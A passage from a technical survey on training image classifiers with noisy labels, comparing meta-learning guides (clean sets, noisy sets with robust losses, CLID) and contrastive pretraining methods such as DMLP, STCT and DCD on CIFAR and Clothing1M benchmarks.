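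Ren and colleagues varied the size of the clean set on CIFAR-10 with 40% of labels flipped to one class. Their method lost only about two points of accuracy with 15 clean images, and it stopped improving beyond 100. Fine-tuning an ordinary network on the clean images did much worse with 15 images but caught up at around 1,000. They conclude that the clean set works more as a regulariser than as a source of training data. The test covers one easy kind of noise, in which a few images are enough to show which class has too many labels. Zhang and colleagues kept their clean set at 2,000 images and Nguyen and Ta at 1,000, so neither paper shows how much its gains depend on the size of the clean set.

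The make-up of the clean set probably matters more than its size. Suppose it has one image from each of nine classes but no frogs, and a training frog has similarity 0.1 to all nine. With uniform predictions, the correct label "frog" scores 9 × 0.1 × (−0.1) = −0.09, while the wrong label "dog" scores +0.01. Under the rule of Ren and colleagues, correctly labelled frogs then get zero weight, while some mislabelled ones get positive weight. A wrong label in the clean set does similar harm, because it raises the weight of training images with the same mistake.

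Using a clean set can lower accuracy when the training labels are already right, even if the clean set is correct and balanced. On CIFAR-10 without noise, Shu and colleagues report 95.6% for ordinary training, 94.5% for Meta-Weight-Net and 92.4% for the method of Ren and colleagues. On CIFAR-100, the method of Ren and colleagues scores seven points below ordinary training. Ren and colleagues attribute the loss to the bias of any small sample, since their method favours the training images that suit the 1,000 in the clean set. Collecting a clean set can also be expensive or impossible, and Nguyen and Ta propose building one automatically from the noisy data.

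## Can meta-learning do without a clean set?

Meta-learning can do without a clean set when the label noise is simple. If errors depend only on an image's true class, and the correct label is still the most common one for each class, then a large set of noisy labels can guide training about as well as a thousand or more clean ones. If similar images tend to have the same wrong label, a noisy set steers training toward that label, however large the set is.

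### What a clean set costs

In CIFAR experiments, a clean set requires no extra labelling, because the experimenter sets some images aside before corrupting the labels of the rest. Outside such experiments, someone has to check every guiding image, and the set should be balanced across classes. On CIFAR-100, a random draw of 1,000 images contains ten of each class only on average, and a labeller would have to look at about 2,000 to find ten of nearly every class. *CLID-MU* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes this point and proposes a guide that uses no labels. For medical images, the labeller also has to be an expert.

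### What goes wrong with a noisy guide

Meta-learning raises the weight of a training image when its gradient points the same way as the guiding set's. Suppose all cats have the same features, and 40% of the guiding labels are wrong, spread evenly over nine other classes. The table shows the agreement score of a training image of a cat at the start of training, when the network gives every class a probability of 0.1, and later, when it gives every cat a "cat" probability of 0.99.

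| Guiding labels and loss | Start: labelled "cat" | Start: labelled "dog" | Late: labelled "cat" | Late: labelled "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, cross-entropy | 0.90 | −0.10 | 0.0001 | −0.011 |
| Noisy, cross-entropy | 0.50 | −0.056 | −0.004 | 0.43 |
| Noisy, mean absolute error | 0.10 | −0.011 | 0.0001 | −0.012 |

Early in training, noise in the guiding set only weakens the signal. Later it reverses the signal, because the guiding set's gradient pushes the "cat" probability back down towards the noisy posterior of 0.6. A cat labelled "dog" also pushes that probability down, so it gains weight. Zhang and colleagues showed that with a clean guiding set, the signal merely fades late in training.

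Hu and colleagues trained Meta-Weight-Net with 1,000 guiding images from the noisy training data instead of a clean set. On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, the best epoch reached 92.6% accuracy, slightly above the 91.8% with a clean guide, but picking that epoch required the clean test set. When they averaged the five saved networks with the lowest loss on the noisy guide, accuracy was 56.5%. The guiding images came from the training data, so the networks with the lowest guiding loss were probably those that had memorised the wrong labels.

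### A guiding loss that tolerates noise

Ghosh and Lan, in *Do We Really Need Gold Samples for Sample Weighting under Label Noise?*, keep the noisy guide but measure its loss with mean absolute error. Suppose that each guiding label has a probability η of being redrawn at random from all K classes. For an image of true class y, the expected gradient is

(1 − η) × ∇L(y) + (η/K) × ∇[sum of L(c) over all classes c].

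The sum in brackets is constant for mean absolute error, so its gradient is zero. The noisy gradient is therefore 1 − η times the clean one and has the same direction. The proof makes no assumption about the training labels or the classifier's own loss, so the classifier can keep cross-entropy and avoid the slow learning that mean absolute error causes in deep networks. Only the small weighting network depends on the robust loss.

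The result holds only on average, while each step uses just 100 guiding images. Ghosh and Lan's bound on the size of the remaining gradient grows by a factor of at least 1/(1 − η), so at η = 0.8 reaching the same bound takes at least 25 times as many steps. The noisy gradient also matches that of a clean guide using mean absolute error, which Meta-Weight-Net doesn't normally use.

The main limit is that the noise in the guiding labels must be uniform. If 40% of guiding trucks are labelled "automobile", the expected gradient is 0.6 × ∇L(truck) + 0.4 × ∇L(automobile), and the automobile term doesn't cancel. At the start of training on ten classes, a truck labelled "truck" then scores 0.10 and a truck labelled "automobile" scores 0.06, so both gain weight. Ghosh and Lan point out that averaging over every possible choice of wrong class recovers the clean direction, but a dataset contains only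 one such choice. The training labels can have any kind of noise, but this helps little when the guiding set comes from the same noisy data.

The experiments used 1,000 guiding images and a Wide ResNet-28-10. Under "flip" noise, all the mislabelled images in a class get the label of the same other class. The figures are test accuracies in per cent.

| Guiding labels and loss | CIFAR-10, 60% uniform | CIFAR-10, 30% flip | CIFAR-100, 60% uniform | CIFAR-100, 30% flip |
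|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, cross-entropy | 86.5 | 91.0 | 63.3 | 66.8 |
| Noisy, cross-entropy | 84.3 | 92.0 | 55.8 | 66.4 |
| Noisy, mean absolute error | 86.3 | 88.7 | 63.8 | 66.7 |

The robust loss makes up for the missing clean labels under uniform noise, as the theorem predicts, but it does worse than plain cross-entropy on the same noisy guide under flip noise on CIFAR-10.

Ghosh and Lan also measured how often a correctly labelled image had a higher weight than a mislabelled one. On CIFAR-10 with 20% noise spread over two wrong classes, this happened 95% of the time with the clean guide but only 25% with noisy cross-entropy, below the 50% expected by chance. Yet the network trained with the noisy guide was slightly more accurate, at 90.7% against 90.3%. Ren and colleagues had also got good results with random weights, so good test accuracy is weak evidence that a guide gives mislabelled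 images lower weights.

### Measuring accuracy on noisy labels

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Set a Thief to Catch a Thief*, use accuracy to justify a noisy guide. They prove that the most accurate classifier on noisy data is also the most accurate on clean data under these conditions:

1. The recorded label depends only on the true class, not on the particular image.
2. For every class, the true label is more likely than any single wrong label, so the diagonal entry is the largest in each row of the transition matrix.
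3. A perfect classifier exists, which means that every image certainly belongs to one class.

In the proof, a classifier that assigns a share Cᵢⱼ of the images of class i to class j has an accuracy on noisy labels equal to the average over the classes of Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ. Since Tᵢᵢ is the largest entry in row i, the sum is greatest when the classifier assigns every image to its true class. With 40% asymmetric noise, for example, predicting "truck" for a truck matches the recorded label 60% of the time, while predicting "automobile" matches it 40% of the time. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) had already proved that accuracy is robust to this kind of noise, and used a noisy validation set to choose which network should teach another.

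The noisy set has to be large to give a precise estimate of accuracy. At a nominal 80% symmetric noise, with the true class included in the draw, a correct prediction matches the recorded label 28% of the time and a wrong one 8%, so a five-point change in clean accuracy changes the measured accuracy by only one point. By the bound that Wang and colleagues use, accuracy measured on 25,000 noisy labels is within 0.9 points of its expected value at least 96% of the time, which corresponds to 4.5 points of clean accuracy. With 1,000 noisy labels, the margin is more than 22 points of clean accuracy.

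The third condition matters when classes overlap. Suppose a blurry picture is a truck with probability 0.7 and an automobile with probability 0.3. If 40% of trucks get the label "automobile", the recorded label is "truck" with probability 0.42 and "automobile" with probability 0.58, so the best classifier on noisy data wrongly picks "automobile". *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) proves that, when classes may overlap and the noise rates are unknown, noisy data determine the best clean classifier only if there are two equally common classes. Most CIFAR pictures are clear enough that this matters little.

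### When errors depend on the image

Instance-dependent noise breaks the first condition, even if the average error rates look harmless. Take again the fluffy grey cats that annotators label "dog" 60% of the time, and suppose they are a tenth of all cats and annotators label 5% of the others "dog". Then 89.5% of cats have the right label, so a classifier that recognises every cat agrees with 89.5% of the recorded labels. A classifier that calls every fluffy grey cat a dog but recognises all the others agrees with 91.5%. The worse classifier therefore scores higher, and a larger guiding set makes this more certain.

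If annotators mislabelled only 40% of the fluffy grey cats, the correct classifier would again score highest on the noisy labels. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) gives the exact condition, that the noise must not change the most likely class of any image. This is weaker than requiring errors to depend only on the class. With two classes, for example, *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) shows that the error rate can vary from image to image without changing the best classifier, as long as it stays below one half and doesn't depend on the image's true class.

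*Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) proves that when label errors depend on both the image and its class, any algorithm trained only on noisy labels has a worst-case excess error proportional to the average noise rate. Avoiding this error requires clean examples or strong assumptions about the data.

### How STCT corrects labels

Wang and colleagues' method, STCT, uses the noisy guide to correct labels:

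1. Train a network with SimCLR, without labels, and compute the features of every training image.
2. Split the training set at random into two halves, and use the recorded labels of one half as the guide.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the labels of the other half from their features, and measure its squared error on the guide.
4. Move the labels in the fitted half in the direction that lowers this error.
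5. Repeat with new random halves. After 29 splits, the chance that every one of 50,000 images has been in the half being corrected is 99.99%.
6. Trust the images whose corrected labels match those of their nearest neighbours, treat the others as unlabelled, and train the network further. Then return to step 2 with the improved features.

A linear model has an exact solution, so STCT needs no trial training step. The theorem doesn't fully explain why the procedure works, because it concerns accuracy while STCT minimises squared error. Both halves also have the same noise, so a model fitted to one is already close to the best fit for the other. Step 4 by itself therefore gives little reason for wrong labels to become right, and the support for the corrections is experimental.

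DMLP, the closest earlier method, also corrects labels with a linear model but needs a clean guiding set. The table shows the test accuracy and the percentage of training labels that are right after correction.

| Dataset and noise | DMLP: labels right | DMLP: accuracy | STCT: labels right | STCT: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 80% symmetric | 86.3 | 93.5 | 96.9 | 95.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% asymmetric | 86.1 | 93.9 | 97.9 | 95.6 |
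| CIFAR-100, 80% symmetric | 65.2 | 63.5 | 73.5 | 72.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% asymmetric | 68.7 | 68.4 | 71.9 | 75.6 |

At 90% symmetric noise, STCT reached 95.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 69.3% on CIFAR-100. Like DivideMix's, the CIFAR-10 result implies that a label replaced at random can still be the true class, so about 72% of labels are actually wrong in the 80% experiment.

STCT also retrains its features, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the guide. Wang and colleagues isolated it by keeping the SimCLR features and the correction procedure fixed and changing only the guiding set. On CIFAR-10, the noisy guide corrected more labels than 1,000 clean images did and about as many as 1,500 to 3,000, but a larger clean set corrected more.

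Random noisy images also worked better as a guiding set than images selected because they looked clean. At 80% symmetric noise, 92.6% of labels were right after correction with the random guide, compared with 74.4% with a guide of low-loss images. A guide chosen by agreement with nearest neighbours corrected nothing at that noise rate, and the low-loss guide corrected nothing at 40% asymmetric noise. Wang and colleagues suggest that such rules choose an unrepresentative part of the data. Heck, Geishauser and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Noisy Labels via Self-Taught On-the-Fly Meta Loss Rescaling*, use the weighting function itself to choose its guiding examples during training. They report consistent gains, but on language tasks.

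Without label correction, accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 80% noise fell from 95.2% to 92.1%, so the features and the semi-supervised training account for much of STCT's performance. The corresponding results for CIFAR-100 are less reliable, because the paper gives identical scores for versions of the method with different parts removed, probably through a copying error.

Wang and colleagues did not test artificial instance-dependent noise, the case that their theorem leaves out. The nearest evidence is from human labels, where STCT reached 95.4% on the noisiest CIFAR-10 labels, against 93.2% for DivideMix, and 73.6% on CIFAR-100, against 71.1%. For most of these images, people evidently still choose the right class often enough for the method to work. ProMix is slightly ahead of STCT on both datasets in the figures that Zhu and colleagues quote.

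### A guide without labels

CLID-MU replaces the guiding labels with a comparison between two layers of the network. If training has gone well, images with similar features should also get similar predictions. Hu and colleagues measure this for a batch of m images:

1. For each pair of images, compute the cosine similarity of their features, divide it by a temperature of 0.5 and exponentiate it. This gives the feature graph.
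2. For each pair, compute the cosine similarity of their predicted class probabilities. This gives the output graph.
3. Divide every row of each graph by its sum, so that each row adds up to one.
4. Compute the cross-entropy between matching rows, with the output graph as the target, and divide the total by m².

The result is called the cross-layer information divergence, or CLID. Suppose a batch has two cat images and one dog image. The cat images have a feature similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.2 to the dog image, and the network is certain of every prediction.

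| Similar pair in the features | Same predicted class | CLID |
|---|---|---|
| The two cats | The two cats | 0.22 |
| The two cats | Second cat and dog | 0.37 |
| Second cat and dog | Second cat and dog | 0.22 |

In the second row, the network has memorised a wrong label for the second cat without changing that cat's features, and CLID rises. CLID replaces the clean loss in Meta-Weight-Net's trial step, so an image gains weight if learning its label would make the two graphs more alike. The graphs would also match if the network gave every image the same features and the same prediction. To prevent this, Hu and colleagues block the gradient through part of the calculation.

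To check that CLID tracks performance, they trained a ResNet-34 on each CIFAR dataset with symmetric noise from 0% to 80% and with human labels. In every epoch, they compared CLID on the test images with the cross-entropy on the correct test labels. The two were strongly correlated throughout training. But each correlation uses only six networks and mainly shows that noisier training labels produce both a higher loss and a higher CLID. The experiment doesn't show that CLID can find the better of two networks trained on the same labels, and it didn't include asymmetric noise.

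The next experiment provides better evidence. Hu and colleagues trained Meta-Weight-Net with different guides, used each guide to choose five saved networks, and averaged those networks' predictions. The figures are test accuracies in per cent.

| Guide | CIFAR-10, 60% symmetric | CIFAR-10, 40% asymmetric | CIFAR-10, 40% instance-dependent | CIFAR-100, 60% symmetric | CIFAR-100, 40% asymmetric | CIFAR-100, 40% instance-dependent |
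|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean labels | 87.1 | 92.0 | 91.4 | 66.0 | 64.7 | 72.9 |
| Noisy labels, cross-entropy | 46.1 | 51.7 | 53.3 | 9.4 | 16.1 | 16.7 |
| Low-loss images | 87.5 | 92.0 | 91.5 | 64.3 | 64.1 | 71.5 |
| Noisy labels, mean absolute error | 87.3 | 92.1 | 91.8 | 64.4 | 65.1 | 72.7 |
| CLID | 87.3 | 91.9 | 92.3 | 66.0 | 67.7 | 73.1 |

CLID matches the accuracy reached with 1,000 clean labels in almost every setting, and beats it by three points on CIFAR-100 with asymmetric noise. On CIFAR-10, every guide except noisy cross-entropy gives nearly the same accuracy.

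Hu and colleagues repeated the comparison with VRI, which learns a vector that rescales each image's class scores (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *Variational Rectification Inference for Learning with Noisy Labels*). CLID beat the clean guide in all five noise settings on CIFAR-100 but lost to it under symmetric noise on CIFAR-10. Stronger methods are available. On the noisiest human labels for CIFAR-10, SOP, which models the noise with extra parameters, reached 93.2% accuracy, while VRI with CLID reached 89.1%.

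### When both layers are wrong

The last row of the three-image table shows the weakness of CLID. If the features of the second cat also move towards the dog, CLID returns to 0.22, its value for the correct answer. Swapping the names of two classes throughout also leaves CLID unchanged, so the network can learn which group is which only from the training labels.

The two layers aren't independent, because the predictions are computed from the features by a single linear layer. CLID can therefore more easily detect a wrong label that the last layer has memorised than one that has changed the features. Under instance-dependent noise, a network may place fluffy grey cats among the dogs in both layers. Under asymmetric noise, it may confuse trucks with automobiles in both layers, because they look alike.

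A test with few labels is consistent with this. Hu and colleagues gave FixMatch, a semi-supervised method, 4,000 CIFAR-10 images with noisy labels and treated the rest as unlabelled. Adding CLID raised its accuracy from 51.1% to 84.0% at 50% symmetric noise, and from 61.4% to 81.0% on the noisiest human labels. At 40% asymmetric noise, accuracy rose only from 71.8% to 72.6%. FixMatch trains on its own confident predictions, so it probably spread the wrong labels to similar unlabelled images, leading both layers to make the same mistakes.

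## What is gained by combining contrastive features with meta-learning?

Contrastive pretraining produces features that wrong labels have not distorted, and meta-learning can then use a few trusted labels to correct the rest. The combination helps most when nearly all labels are wrong or when mislabeled images from one class are given the label of a similar class. Under symmetric noise, most of the improvement comes from the contrastive features, and the meta-learning step usually adds a few points of accuracy.

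### Why the two fit together

In the earlier example with two clean images, the training image's correct label scored 0.71 and the wrong one 0.01, because its features were much closer to the clean image of its true class. If training on wrong labels had distorted the features enough to swap the training image's similarities to the two clean images, the scores would have swapped too, and the wrong label would have received more weight. Contrastive pretraining uses no labels, so wrong labels can't distort the features during it.

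Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Noisy Labels with Decoupled Meta Label Purifier*, tested whether keeping the features fixed improves label correction. They compared MLC, which trains a classifier and a label corrector together, with a version that trained the classifier on noisy labels for 70 epochs and froze it before correcting the labels. On CIFAR-10 with 50% and 90% symmetric noise, the frozen version corrected the labels more accurately, even though its features came from noisy training. Freezing stops mistakes in the corrected labels from affecting the features.

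Fixed features also reduce the computation needed for correction. The network processes each image once, and the meta step then works on only the 20,480 weights of a final layer (2,048 features times ten classes), not the millions in a whole network. As in STCT, a linear layer removes the need for a trial training step. Lin and colleagues, who correct labels using stored features, found that the correction took about 1% of total training time on CIFAR. On Clothing1M, their method averaged 0.55 hours per epoch, compared with 3.00 for EMLC, which differentiates through a training step of the whole network.

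### The procedure in four steps

1. Pretrain a network on the training images with a contrastive loss. The main choice is how much computation to spend. Pretraining has failed if a linear classifier fitted to some of the clean images does badly on the others.
2. Choose a starting label for each image, either the recorded label or the prediction of a linear classifier trained on the recorded labels. With 20% noise on CIFAR-100, about 80% of recorded labels are right, but such a classifier scored only 62.6% on test images in Tu and colleagues' experiments. With 80% noise it scored 58.4%, far better than the recorded labels. If the clean set consists of training images that someone has checked, one can compare both options with the true labels. Predictions that match them less often than the recorded labels do are a sign of failure.
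3. Correct the starting labels by meta-learning. The choice is the guide, which can be a clean set or, if errors depend only on the class, part of the noisy data. The correction has failed if the guiding loss keeps falling while labels of checked images outside the guide don't improve. This can easily happen. A batch of 7,000 images in ten classes has 70,000 adjustable label values, while 1,000 clean images supply only 10,000 targets, so many wrong sets of labels can fit the guide.
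4. Train the final classifier on the corrected labels, with plain cross-entropy or with a method that tolerates the remaining errors, such as DivideMix. If accuracy on held-out clean images peaks and then falls, the network is memorising those errors.

### DMLP

Tu and colleagues' Decoupled Meta Label Purifier (DMLP) follows this procedure with a linear model. Newer methods have outperformed it since 2023, including Wang and colleagues' STCT, which also separates feature learning from label correction.

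DMLP starts from the recorded labels and features from SimCLR. In each iteration, it takes 7,000 training images, with their features in the rows of a matrix F and their labels in the rows of Y. It then fits a linear model w by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights:

minimise ‖σ(Y) − Fw‖² + λ‖w‖².

Here σ is a softmax applied to each row of Y, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The exact solution is

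w = (FᵀF + λI)⁻¹ Fᵀ σ(Y),

where I is the identity matrix. For a clean image with features f, the model therefore predicts

y′ = σ(Y)ᵀ a, with a = F(FᵀF + λI)⁻¹ f.

The vector a holds one number per training image, and Tu and colleagues interpret it as that image's similarity to the clean image. The prediction is a sum of the training labels weighted by similarity. DMLP compares it with the clean image's true label y through the loss

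‖y′ − y‖² + H(y′),

averaged over the clean images, where H is the entropy and favours confident predictions. It then moves Y a small step in the direction that lowers this loss.

Suppose two training cats each have a similarity of 0.5 to a clean cat, and one is labelled "cat" and the other "dog". Without the softmax and the entropy term, the prediction is half "cat" and half "dog". The gradient depends on each image's similarity and not on its own label, so it shifts both labels towards "cat" by the same amount. The error would reach zero when the correct label was 1.5 for "cat" and −0.5 for "dog", and the wrong label was only half corrected, at 0.5 for each class. The softmax prevents this by keeping every label entry between 0 and 1, so the prediction is correct only when both labels are correct.

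This correction is slow, so DMLP also trains an ordinary linear classifier on the corrected labels and periodically replaces all labels with the classifier's predictions. On CIFAR-10 at 80% symmetric noise, a new network trained on the final labels reached 93.5% accuracy, compared with 79.9% using the ridge-regression step alone and 91.1% using the classifier alone. The classifier doesn't use the clean images, so those images added 2.4 points at this noise rate. They added 25 points at 90% noise and 1.2 points on Clothing1M.

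### How much DMLP's correction adds

The table compares DMLP with methods that lack one of its parts. DMLP and MLC used 1,000 clean images. C2D starts DivideMix from a contrastively pretrained network and uses no clean set. Figures are the highest test accuracies (%) reached during training under symmetric noise.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 20% | 80% | 90% | CIFAR-100, 20% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
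| MLC, no pretraining | 92.6 | 77.4 | 67.9 | 66.8 | 21.8 | 15.0 |
| MLC, SimCLR start, whole network trained | 91.8 | 77.6 | 72.9 | 62.2 | 46.5 | 39.6 |
| MLC, SimCLR features frozen | 92.0 | 89.0 | 88.9 | 65.9 | 54.4 | 54.2 |
| Linear classifier on SimCLR features, no correction | 89.1 | 87.3 | 85.1 | 62.6 | 58.4 | 53.2 |
| DMLP, linear classifier | 91.3 | 90.3 | 89.3 | 65.7 | 60.2 | 57.6 |
| DMLP, new network | 94.7 | 93.5 | 92.8 | 72.7 | 63.5 | 61.3 |
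| C2D | 96.3 | 94.4 | 93.5 | 78.6 | 67.7 | 58.7 |
| DMLP, then DivideMix | 96.3 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 79.9 | 68.6 | 65.8 |

Tu and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps methods like MLC only marginally unless the features are frozen. Their CIFAR-10 results at 80% noise support this, since starting from SimCLR barely changed MLC's accuracy but freezing the features raised it by more than 11 points. On CIFAR-100 at 80% noise, however, starting from SimCLR more than doubled MLC's accuracy without freezing.

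DMLP's correction adds 1.8 to 4.4 points to the same kind of classifier on frozen features. Part of this gain may come from having 1,000 clean labels, which the uncorrected classifier lacked. On Clothing1M, Tu and colleagues report 46.1% for the uncorrected classifier and 77.3% for DMLP's, but the first figure is suspiciously low, because plain cross-entropy training reaches about 69%.

To measure what correction adds to DivideMix, Tu and colleagues ran DivideMix from a SimCLR start without corrected labels. At 90% noise on CIFAR-10, it reached 85.7%, 8.6 points below the result with correction. But C2D, which is essentially the same combination, scores 93.5% in the table, only 0.8 points below the result with correction. The gain over C2D is 7.1 points on CIFAR-100 at 90% noise and 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 with 40% asymmetric noise (95.0% against 93.4%), but at most 1.3 points in every other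 column.

With 100% symmetric noise, DMLP with DivideMix still reached 91.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 60.1% on CIFAR-100. DMLP therefore depends little on the recorded labels at very high noise rates, where most of its accuracy comes from the 1,000 clean labels, the contrastive features and the semi-supervised training.

DMLP depends only weakly on the choice of features. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 0.4 to 0.7 points when the SimCLR features came from a ResNet-18 instead of a ResNet-50. The size of the clean set mattered somewhat more. On Clothing1M, accuracy fell from 77.3% to 75.5% when Tu and colleagues used only a tenth of the clean images.

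### Class centres learned by meta-learning

A method from 2025 by Mu, Qu and colleagues, in *Meta-Learning Dynamic Center Distance*, trains the features and the weights together instead of in separate stages. It tries to make use of the hard, correctly labelled images that small-loss selection tends to discard. The method, DCD, uses 2% of the dataset as a clean set, which is 1,000 images on CIFAR. After a warm-up, it works as follows:

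1. Split the training images into probably clean and probably noisy ones, and replace recorded labels that contradict a confident prediction.
2. Give each image i two weights, αᵢ for its recorded label and βᵢ for its pseudo-label, and adjust them by meta-learning to lower the loss on the clean set.
3. Compute a centre for each class from the features of its images, weighting image i by αᵢ + βᵢ.
4. Measure the distance dᵢ from each image to its class centre, and set its weight in the classification loss to exp(dᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(dⱼ) over all images.
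5. Add a SimCLR-style contrastive loss on the probably noisy images only.

If three images lie at distances 1, 2 and 3 from their centres, their weights are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Giving the farthest image the most weight helps if it is a hard image with a correct label, but hurts if it is a mislabelled one that the first step missed. The formula for the centre also divides by the number of images instead of the total weight, so the centre is a true weighted average only if the weights average 1.

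DCD reached 95.1% on CIFAR-10 and 65.3% on CIFAR-100 at 90% symmetric noise. L2B, an earlier method that also meta-learns weights for recorded labels and pseudo-labels, reached 94.4% and 60.7%. On Clothing1M, DCD reached 78.3%, almost the same as DMLP with DivideMix at 78.2%. Mu and colleagues also removed one part of DCD at a time. The figures are their highest test accuracies, in per cent.

| Version | CIFAR-10, 50% | 80% | 90% | CIFAR-100, 50% | 80% | 90% |
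|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 96.3 | 95.3 | 95.1 | 80.7 | 73.4 | 65.3 |
| Without meta-learning | 95.7 | 94.7 | 93.8 | 79.3 | 72.2 | 63.9 |
| Without the contrastive loss | 95.5 | 94.9 | 94.2 | 79.8 | 72.3 | 64.7 |
| Without the distance weights | 95.8 | 94.7 | 93.0 | 78.5 | 68.7 | 63.3 |

Removing meta-learning lowers accuracy by 0.6 to 1.4 points, and removing the contrastive loss lowers it by 0.4 to 1.1. These differences are small. The supplement to *Meta-Learning Dynamic Center Distance* reports 93.9% for the full method on CIFAR-10 at 90% noise, 1.2 points below the main result for the same setting. That gap is about as large as the effect of removing either component.

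Most of DCD's lead over older methods must come from parts that Mu and colleagues didn't remove in their ablation. On CIFAR-100 at 90% noise, DCD scores 63.9% without meta-learning, while UniCon, from which it takes its contrastive loss and several settings, scores 44.8%. Mu and colleagues didn't remove meta-learning and the contrastive loss together, so their ablation can't show whether each makes the other more useful.

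### Separating the two contributions

Testing whether contrastive features and meta-learning reinforce each other takes four runs: neither, each alone, and both. Ghosh and Lan (2021) come closest to this in *Contrastive Learning Improves Model Robustness Under Label Noise*. Starting from SimCLR features, they trained the whole network with cross-entropy, generalised cross-entropy or Meta-Weight-Net, and compared test accuracies. Meta-Weight-Net learned its example weights from 1,000 clean images.

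| Start | Training | CIFAR-10, 80% symmetric | 90% symmetric | 40% asymmetric | CIFAR-100, 80% symmetric | 90% symmetric | 40% asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Cross-entropy | 62.9 | 42.7 | 80.1 | 19.9 | 10.1 | 42.7 |
| Random | Meta-Weight-Net | 69.7 | 25.8 | 89.7 | 30.6 | 5.3 | 56.1 |
| SimCLR | Cross-entropy | 88.8 | 82.9 | 88.4 | 59.8 | 52.1 | 54.3 |
| SimCLR | Generalised cross-entropy | 90.9 | 88.5 | 90.3 | 63.3 | 55.9 | 59.3 |
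| SimCLR | Meta-Weight-Net | 91.5 | 90.2 | 92.6 | 64.1 | 57.6 | 64.9 |

At 80% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, SimCLR initialisation adds 26 points to cross-entropy, and Meta-Weight-Net adds 3 more. Generalised cross-entropy, which needs no clean images for its weights, comes within 2 points of Meta-Weight-Net in all four symmetric-noise columns. Meta-learning contributes more under asymmetric noise, where it beats cross-entropy with the same initialisation by 4 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 on CIFAR-100.

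Contrastive features and meta-learning reinforce each other only at 90% noise. At that level, Meta-Weight-Net did worse than cross-entropy from a random start, but from a SimCLR start it did 7 points better on CIFAR-10 and 5 points better on CIFAR-100. With random features, similarity to clean images is probably not informative enough for meta-learning to find the few correct labels. At 20% symmetric noise on CIFAR-100, the SimCLR start didn't help Meta-Weight-Net (73.2% against 74.0%).

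The random-start figures for cross-entropy come from other papers, which used smaller networks. Meta-Weight-Net from a random start used a Wide ResNet-28-10, and the SimCLR rows used a ResNet-50. The choice of network can't explain SimCLR's advantage over Meta-Weight-Net from a random start, because the Wide ResNet was more accurate than the ResNet-50 on clean labels. Xue and colleagues also found large gains from SimCLR pretraining, averaging 27% on CIFAR-10 and 16% on CIFAR-100 at 80% noise across several robust methods.

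EMLC's results are further evidence that much of the accuracy comes from pretraining. Taraday and Baskin started it from SimCLR-pretrained weights and reached 91.0% on CIFAR-10 at 80% symmetric noise after only 15 more epochs. Lin and colleagues reran EMLC without SimCLR pretraining, and at 60% noise it peaked at 82.0%, slightly below plain cross-entropy's 82.5%. They also used a different training schedule and a larger clean set, so the comparison isn't exact.

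Good features can also come from pretraining on ImageNet instead of contrastive training. Ghosh and Lan also started Meta-Weight-Net from a network trained on small, correctly labelled ImageNet images. This reached 71.3% on CIFAR-100 at 80% noise, seven points above the SimCLR start, though ImageNet and CIFAR share many classes, which gives the ImageNet start an advantage. On Clothing1M, which shares few classes with ImageNet, Lin and colleagues' method reached 80.2% from an ImageNet start without a contrastive stage, two points above DMLP with DivideMix.

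Pretraining also uses up much of the computation that a more efficient meta step saves. Ghosh and Lan ran SimCLR for 1,000 epochs on CIFAR and for 300 epochs on Clothing1M, the latter on twelve GPUs. Lin and colleagues' entire training run on Clothing1M takes 15 epochs, or about eight hours on one GPU. Nguyen and Ta object that methods like DMLP get part of their accuracy from this extra computation. However, researchers can reuse features learned without labels whenever the labels change, and Tu and colleagues published their CIFAR-10 features so that others can run the correction without repeating the pretraining.

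## What can CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 show, and what can they not?

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 can show how well a method copes with a known amount of a known kind of label noise. They are much weaker evidence of which method will work best on a dataset where people or software made the errors, some classes are rare, and nobody knows the noise rate. Even on CIFAR, many published differences between methods are too small to be meaningful, or come from experiments that differ in more than the method.

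### What known labels make possible

Experimenters who corrupt CIFAR labels keep the originals. They can raise the noise rate in steps while everything else stays the same, and follow how a network treats each mislabelled image during training, as Sarfraz and colleagues did. They can also score label correction directly. For example, the share of labels that are right after STCT's corrections measures the correction better than test accuracy does, because better features or a stronger network can also raise accuracy.

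CIFAR's small images also make it easier to compare methods fairly. Wei and colleagues argue that on large, high-resolution datasets, differences in augmentation, extra data and computing power make comparisons unfair. Most datasets with natural label errors lack verified labels for the majority of their images, so researchers can't count how many labels a method corrected.

### When people make the errors

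Symmetric and asymmetric noise treat every image of a class alike, but human labellers don't, as CIFAR-N shows. Wei and colleagues collected its several sets of human labels from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They rejected workers whose answers followed a fixed pattern but never used the true labels to screen answers.

| Label set | How the label was chosen | Noise rate |
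|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, aggregate | Majority of three workers | 9.0% |
| CIFAR-10N, random 1, 2 and 3 | One worker's answer | 17.2%, 18.1%, 17.6% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst | A wrong answer, if any of the three was wrong | 40.2% |
| CIFAR-100N, 20 broad groups | One worker's answer | 25.6% |
| CIFAR-100N, 100 classes | One worker's answer | 40.2% |

Most papers quote the "worst" set as "40% human noise", but a single worker mislabelled only about 18% of the CIFAR-10 images. The 40% is the share of images that at least one of three workers mislabelled. If the workers had erred independently, that share would have been 44%, so their errors fell on the same images more often than chance would produce. For about 240 images, all three workers agreed on a label other than the official one, and in some of these cases the official label is probably wrong.

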